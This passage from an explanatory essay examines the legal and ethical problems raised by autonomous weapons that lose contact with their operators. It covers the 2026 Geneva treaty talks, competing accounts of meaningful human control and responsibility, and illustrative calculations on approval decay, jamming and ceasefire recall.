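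**Precautions** are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and they must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Without a link, a commander can carry out this last duty only if the weapon can recognise the change and stop by itself.

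A weapon without a link can still be lawful, because the law requires only what is feasible. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or two, so there is little time for a school bus to arrive. A drone that searches for two hours leaves far more time, and its commander can foresee that. The law therefore gives the commander a strong reason to shorten the flight, choose an emptier area or restrict the drone to targets that are hard to confuse with civilian objects, such as warships at sea.

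The duties stay with people and states even when the link is lost. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports the UN's position that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine.

### The draft rules negotiated in Geneva

States have tried to agree on more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind people, but there is no protocol specifically for autonomous weapons yet.

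The convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons came closest to a rule for lost links in its 2023 report. It concluded that states must, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. It suggested that weapons could destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves to stay within those limits. None of these measures requires a link to the operator. Later drafts also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners want.

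The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument", but does not settle whether the instrument should be a binding treaty or something weaker. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted the convention's Review Conference in November to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

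The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

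More than 100 states favoured a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Guardian and the Associated Press. Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine, which has much to gain from drones that resist jamming, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol. The convention decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to prevent a negotiating mandate, and the same could happen in 2028.

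The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on all others. Since 2021 it has also argued that people should be able to supervise the permitted weapons effectively and deactivate them in time. Taken literally, this would be much stricter than US or British policy, because a weapon would have to stop if its operator could not reach it.

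States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority vote. Governments used separate talks to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after making too little progress under the convention. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those bans.

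## Can people control a weapon they cannot reach?

Neither US policy nor the law of war forbids a commander from using a weapon that will be out of contact, but people disagree about whether the commander still controls it. Some say people control the weapon by limiting its targets, area, time and methods beforehand. Others say control means understanding the actual attack and being able to stop it.

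### Limits set before launch

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that people should exercise control in advance. Under his principles, only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill. The weapon may then finish the sequence alone, as long as it stays within the legal, geographical and time limits that people have set.

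Work gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small weapons over a group of vehicles. Each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. He warns that a general rule requiring live supervision could lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which miss far more often.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) applies similar reasoning to lost communications. He imagines a missile that finds an enemy aircraft with its own software where no communications link works. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but Horowitz counts both the commander's authorisation of force and the operator's decision to fire as human judgment. He would extend the argument to a future collaborative combat aircraft that hunts enemy bombers, but he is much more cautious about an autonomous tank, because it would meet a greater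 variety of targets and circumstances.

Commanders also give orders to people they can't reach, such as submarine captains. But unlike a drone that searches alone for six hours, a captain can understand the purpose of an order and notice changes that nobody listed in advance.

The Pentagon once decided that limits set before launch were not enough. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and attack any it found. The tests succeeded, but according to Work, defense leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

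### Being able to stop the attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross sets a stricter standard in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It treats an attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon. That person must make sure every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This includes allowing for changes the person could reasonably foresee.

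The ICRC does not accept advance instructions as a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. Commanders also cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying the weapon was autonomous. If another available weapon would let a person step in before the strike, the law may require commanders to use it.

For weapons that it would not ban outright, the ICRC proposes these limits:

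- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- People must limit how long it operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it can make.
- People may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- People must be able to supervise it, step in and deactivate it, as far as this is feasible. Where it is not, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

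The exception in the last limit matters when communications fail because it leaves room for a weapon that nobody can reach, if the weapon can put itself out of action. The ICRC's earlier statement, *Autonomous weapons*, did not mention this exception.

Work, like the ICRC, wants limits on area and time. But he would let commanders decide whether a weapon needs live supervision, and he would not confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The ICRC's limit on targets is meant to keep the commander's assessment valid for longer. A tank will still be a military object at the end of the weapon's flight, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army is using it.

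### What makes control "meaningful"?

Campaigners want "meaningful human control", but for years nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thought following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets could be enough, even if no person took part in the final attack.

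Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree with Roorda that a person can control something from far away and long in advance. They point out that being present does not guarantee control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. But they reject Roorda's assumption that current procedures will be enough for any future weapon, and propose two conditions, "tracking" and "tracing".

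Tracking means that the system responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and change its behaviour, and it would not report children who were not there. A drone that hits the right truck today fails this test if it would also have hit the truck with children beside it. The philosophers compare this failure to an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background.

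Tracing means that at least one person understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. If programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets this condition. On a related point, Daniels recommends that the Pentagon clarify who holds authority over AI systems throughout their working lives.

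A weapon without a link can in principle meet both conditions. Few relevant facts are likely to change in 15 minutes over empty sea, but many could change in six hours over farmland, where the weapon would meet the tracking condition only if its sensors and software could respond to those changes. These conditions are more useful than asking whether someone is "in the loop", but they don't specify how reliable the weapon must be, and meeting them doesn't make an attack right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack may have it fully under control, which is why the commander is to blame.

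### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He rejects three candidates. It would be unfair to blame the designers for choices they built the machine to make by itself, the commander could not predict or control those choices, and punishing the machine would make little sense. Philosophers call this lack of a responsible party the "responsibility gap". Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

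*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, replies that these weapons are not wrong in principle and argues that the case against them depends on an incoherent assumption. One can press this objection by asking whether the machine really makes decisions. If it does, it may be a candidate for blame; otherwise it is a tool, and the blame belongs to the people who made or used it.

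Another reply is to put some of the blame on the machine, as the title of The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests. This might make sense for a future machine that could understand punishment, but it doesn't help with a drone that follows a search pattern and matches shapes.

The most persuasive reply concerns the decision to launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver who cannot drive carefully but is responsible for an accident because he chose to drink beforehand. Suppose a commander launches 100 drones, knowing that about one in 100 will hit civilians. She cannot predict which drone will do so, but she has chosen to take that risk.

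This leaves errors that nobody could have foreseen. People usually treat an unforeseeable death as an accident, so Sparrow may be asking too much when he requires someone to be responsible for every death. But a commander who launches a weapon without knowing how it will behave has made a choice, and should not escape blame by remaining ignorant.

If a drone loses communications and explodes on its target without having sent any data, investigators may be unable to tell whether a software fault or a reckless order was to blame. Work wants commanders to investigate every unintended attack on civilians, but they need evidence to do so.

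### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Suppose a commander approves a search of a 4 square km area that contains no civilians. Groups of civilians enter it at random, at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one group every five hours. The chance that at least one group has entered after t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−0.2t)

The last column of the table adds a sensor that detects nine in ten groups and makes the drone stop its attack when it detects one. Undetected groups then arrive at a rate of 0.02 an hour.

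| Time since approval | Chance that civilians have entered | Chance that an undetected group has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 1% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 11% |

Without the sensor, a commander who will accept only a 1% chance that the approval is out of date would have to end the search after three minutes. If arrivals are proportional to area, halving the area doubles the time allowed for the same risk. At the same rate per square kilometre, the 62 square miles that LOCAAS could search would receive about eight groups an hour, and there would be a 98% chance of at least one entering within half an hour. A real desert would be far emptier, but the example shows why large areas and long flights worried the Pentagon.

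An outdated approval does not always lead to harm, because civilians may leave again or the drone may attack somewhere else. If each group stays for an hour on average, the chance that any civilians are present after six hours is about 18%, compared with a 70% chance that some have entered by then.

The rate of 0.2 is the weakest part of the calculation. Shelling in a nearby town could send families into the area at four groups an hour, and the chance that at least one group had entered within half an hour would then be 86%. Prior authorisation therefore works best where the rate of change is low and likely to stay low.

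### What onboard sensors can and cannot repair

A sensor can make up for some of the lost contact. The drone does not have to watch the whole area, because the main concern is whether civilians are near the target just before the strike. A camera close to the target may show this better than a distant commander's old photograph.

The table also shows how commanders could waste this advantage. A six-hour flight with the sensor has about the same risk as a half-hour flight without it, so if commanders respond to better sensors by approving flights 12 times as long, they will not make the flights safer.

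A camera cannot detect some changes. A truck that the enemy has returned to its civilian owner may look the same as it did when it carried soldiers. A family may have taken shelter in the building behind it. No ordinary sensor can detect that a commander has promised an ambulance convoy safe passage.

People are especially hard to classify. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one about to fire it may make similar movements. A person's legal status can also change within seconds. This is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even weapons with good cameras.

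The enemy can also exploit a sensor. Dummies dressed as civilians might stop an attack on a real tank, and smoke might hide real civilians.

### When the enemy chooses the moment

Some weapons could be set to find their own targets only after losing the operator link. An enemy who jams the link would then decide when the weapon starts operating without human control. Jamming is likely to be strongest where the fighting is heaviest, so people may lose contact just when the choice of target is hardest. An enemy who wanted to embarrass the other side might jam a drone as it approached a crowded road. Ordinary interference could also cut the link without anyone intending it.

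Under the opposite rule, a weapon must not attack without a link. This makes civilians safer from the weapon, but an enemy can prevent its attacks by jamming the link. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes remotely piloted aircraft that "go stupid" when they lose their links. A force that relied on such aircraft could lose their support during a battle, and its own soldiers or the civilians it was defending might die as a result.

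An invented example shows how the rule affects the enemy's choice. Suppose 100 drones with working links would destroy 50 enemy vehicles. If jamming begins after operators have marked targets for 60 of the drones, 30 of those can still hit their targets. If the other 40 are allowed to search for targets on their own, 10 of them will hit a vehicle.

| What drones may do when jammed | Vehicles lost without jamming | Vehicles lost with jamming | Vehicles saved by jamming |
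|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Finish attacks on marked targets | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Finish those attacks and search for new targets | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Jamming also harms the enemy, since it reveals the jammer's position and may disrupt its own radios. If the enemy considers this harm equal to losing 15 vehicles, it will jam drones that return home or only finish marked attacks, but not drones that can search alone, because jamming those would save only ten vehicles. Allowing drones to act without people could therefore keep the links open and people in charge.

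If jamming is only as bad for the enemy as losing five vehicles, the enemy will jam no matter what the drones are allowed to do, and drones allowed to search will do so without supervision. If it is as bad as losing 30, letting drones finish marked attacks is enough to discourage jamming, and they don't need to be allowed to search. The argument that autonomy discourages jamming therefore holds only for some levels of harm to the enemy. It also fails if the enemy would welcome an attack on civilians.

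Letting drones finish only marked attacks is a compromise that the enemy can undermine by jamming before operators have marked any targets. The drones will then destroy nothing. The table also leaves out mistakes. If the searching drones would hit two civilian vehicles along with the ten extra military ones, the commander has to decide whether destroying those ten justifies the expected civilian deaths.

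One safeguard is to ensure that losing the link never gives a weapon more freedom. A commander who wanted a drone to search alone would have to approve this before launch, for a stated area and time, and the same permission would apply whether or not the link worked. Jamming could still prevent people from supervising the drone.

Work's warning about unguided weapons is relevant here, but a commander may have options besides an autonomous drone and an unguided bomb. A crewed aircraft or a drone on a fibre-optic cable would keep a person involved. The case for letting a weapon act without a communications link is strongest when neither is available and the target is unmistakably military.

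### Recall after a ceasefire

People who are out of contact can also keep fighting after they should have stopped. On 7 May 1945 the German submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland, three days after the German navy had ordered its submarines to stop attacking. The captain said the order had not reached him.

Autonomous weapons could repeat this on a larger scale. Suppose one side launches ten drones an hour and each searches for six hours. At any moment 60 are in the air, and if their links are down when a ceasefire begins, all 60 may continue to attack. If each searches for half an hour, only five are in the air. Negotiators could announce the ceasefire six hours ahead and have both sides stop launching immediately, but people would continue to die during those six hours.

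Once a ceasefire begins, the side that has been jamming has a strong reason to stop, so a recall order may get through. But an underwater vehicle might not receive it for hours. Because an enemy could send a false recall during the war, the weapon must also check that the order is genuine, and it may wrongly reject a real one. If the weapon does not reply, the commander cannot tell whether it received and accepted the order.

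A timer can end an attack without any message. States agreed to a similar safeguard for naval mines in 1907, when they banned unanchored contact mines unless these became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. If a drone's timer starts when the link fails, an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming it for long enough. If the timer starts at launch, jamming cannot shorten the attack, but the drone may remain dangerous for hours after contact is lost.

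The ICRC wants weapons that people cannot supervise to have a backup feature that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. A timer does this only approximately, because a drone with five hours left on its timer cannot detect that a ceasefire has begun.

An attack carried out after the fighting has stopped could restart it. The side that was hit may not be able to tell whether the order was old or new, and the government that launched the weapon may not know what the weapon did, so it could sincerely but wrongly deny responsibility. Escalation could also begin before a war. The ICRC warns of unforeseen interactions between opposing weapons, and two drone patrols might each misclassify the other's evasive turn as an attack. If neither side could reach its drones, nobody could order them to pause.

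Uncrewed machines can also make escalation less likely, because shooting one down need not kill anyone. When Iran destroyed a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But that drone was unarmed, and leaders would probably find it much harder to hold back after an autonomous weapon had killed their soldiers.

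US policy has been stricter about nuclear weapons. Horowitz quotes a 2022 policy review that promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover a conventional drone that has lost its communications link, even if it attacks a radar in an enemy's nuclear missile warning system.
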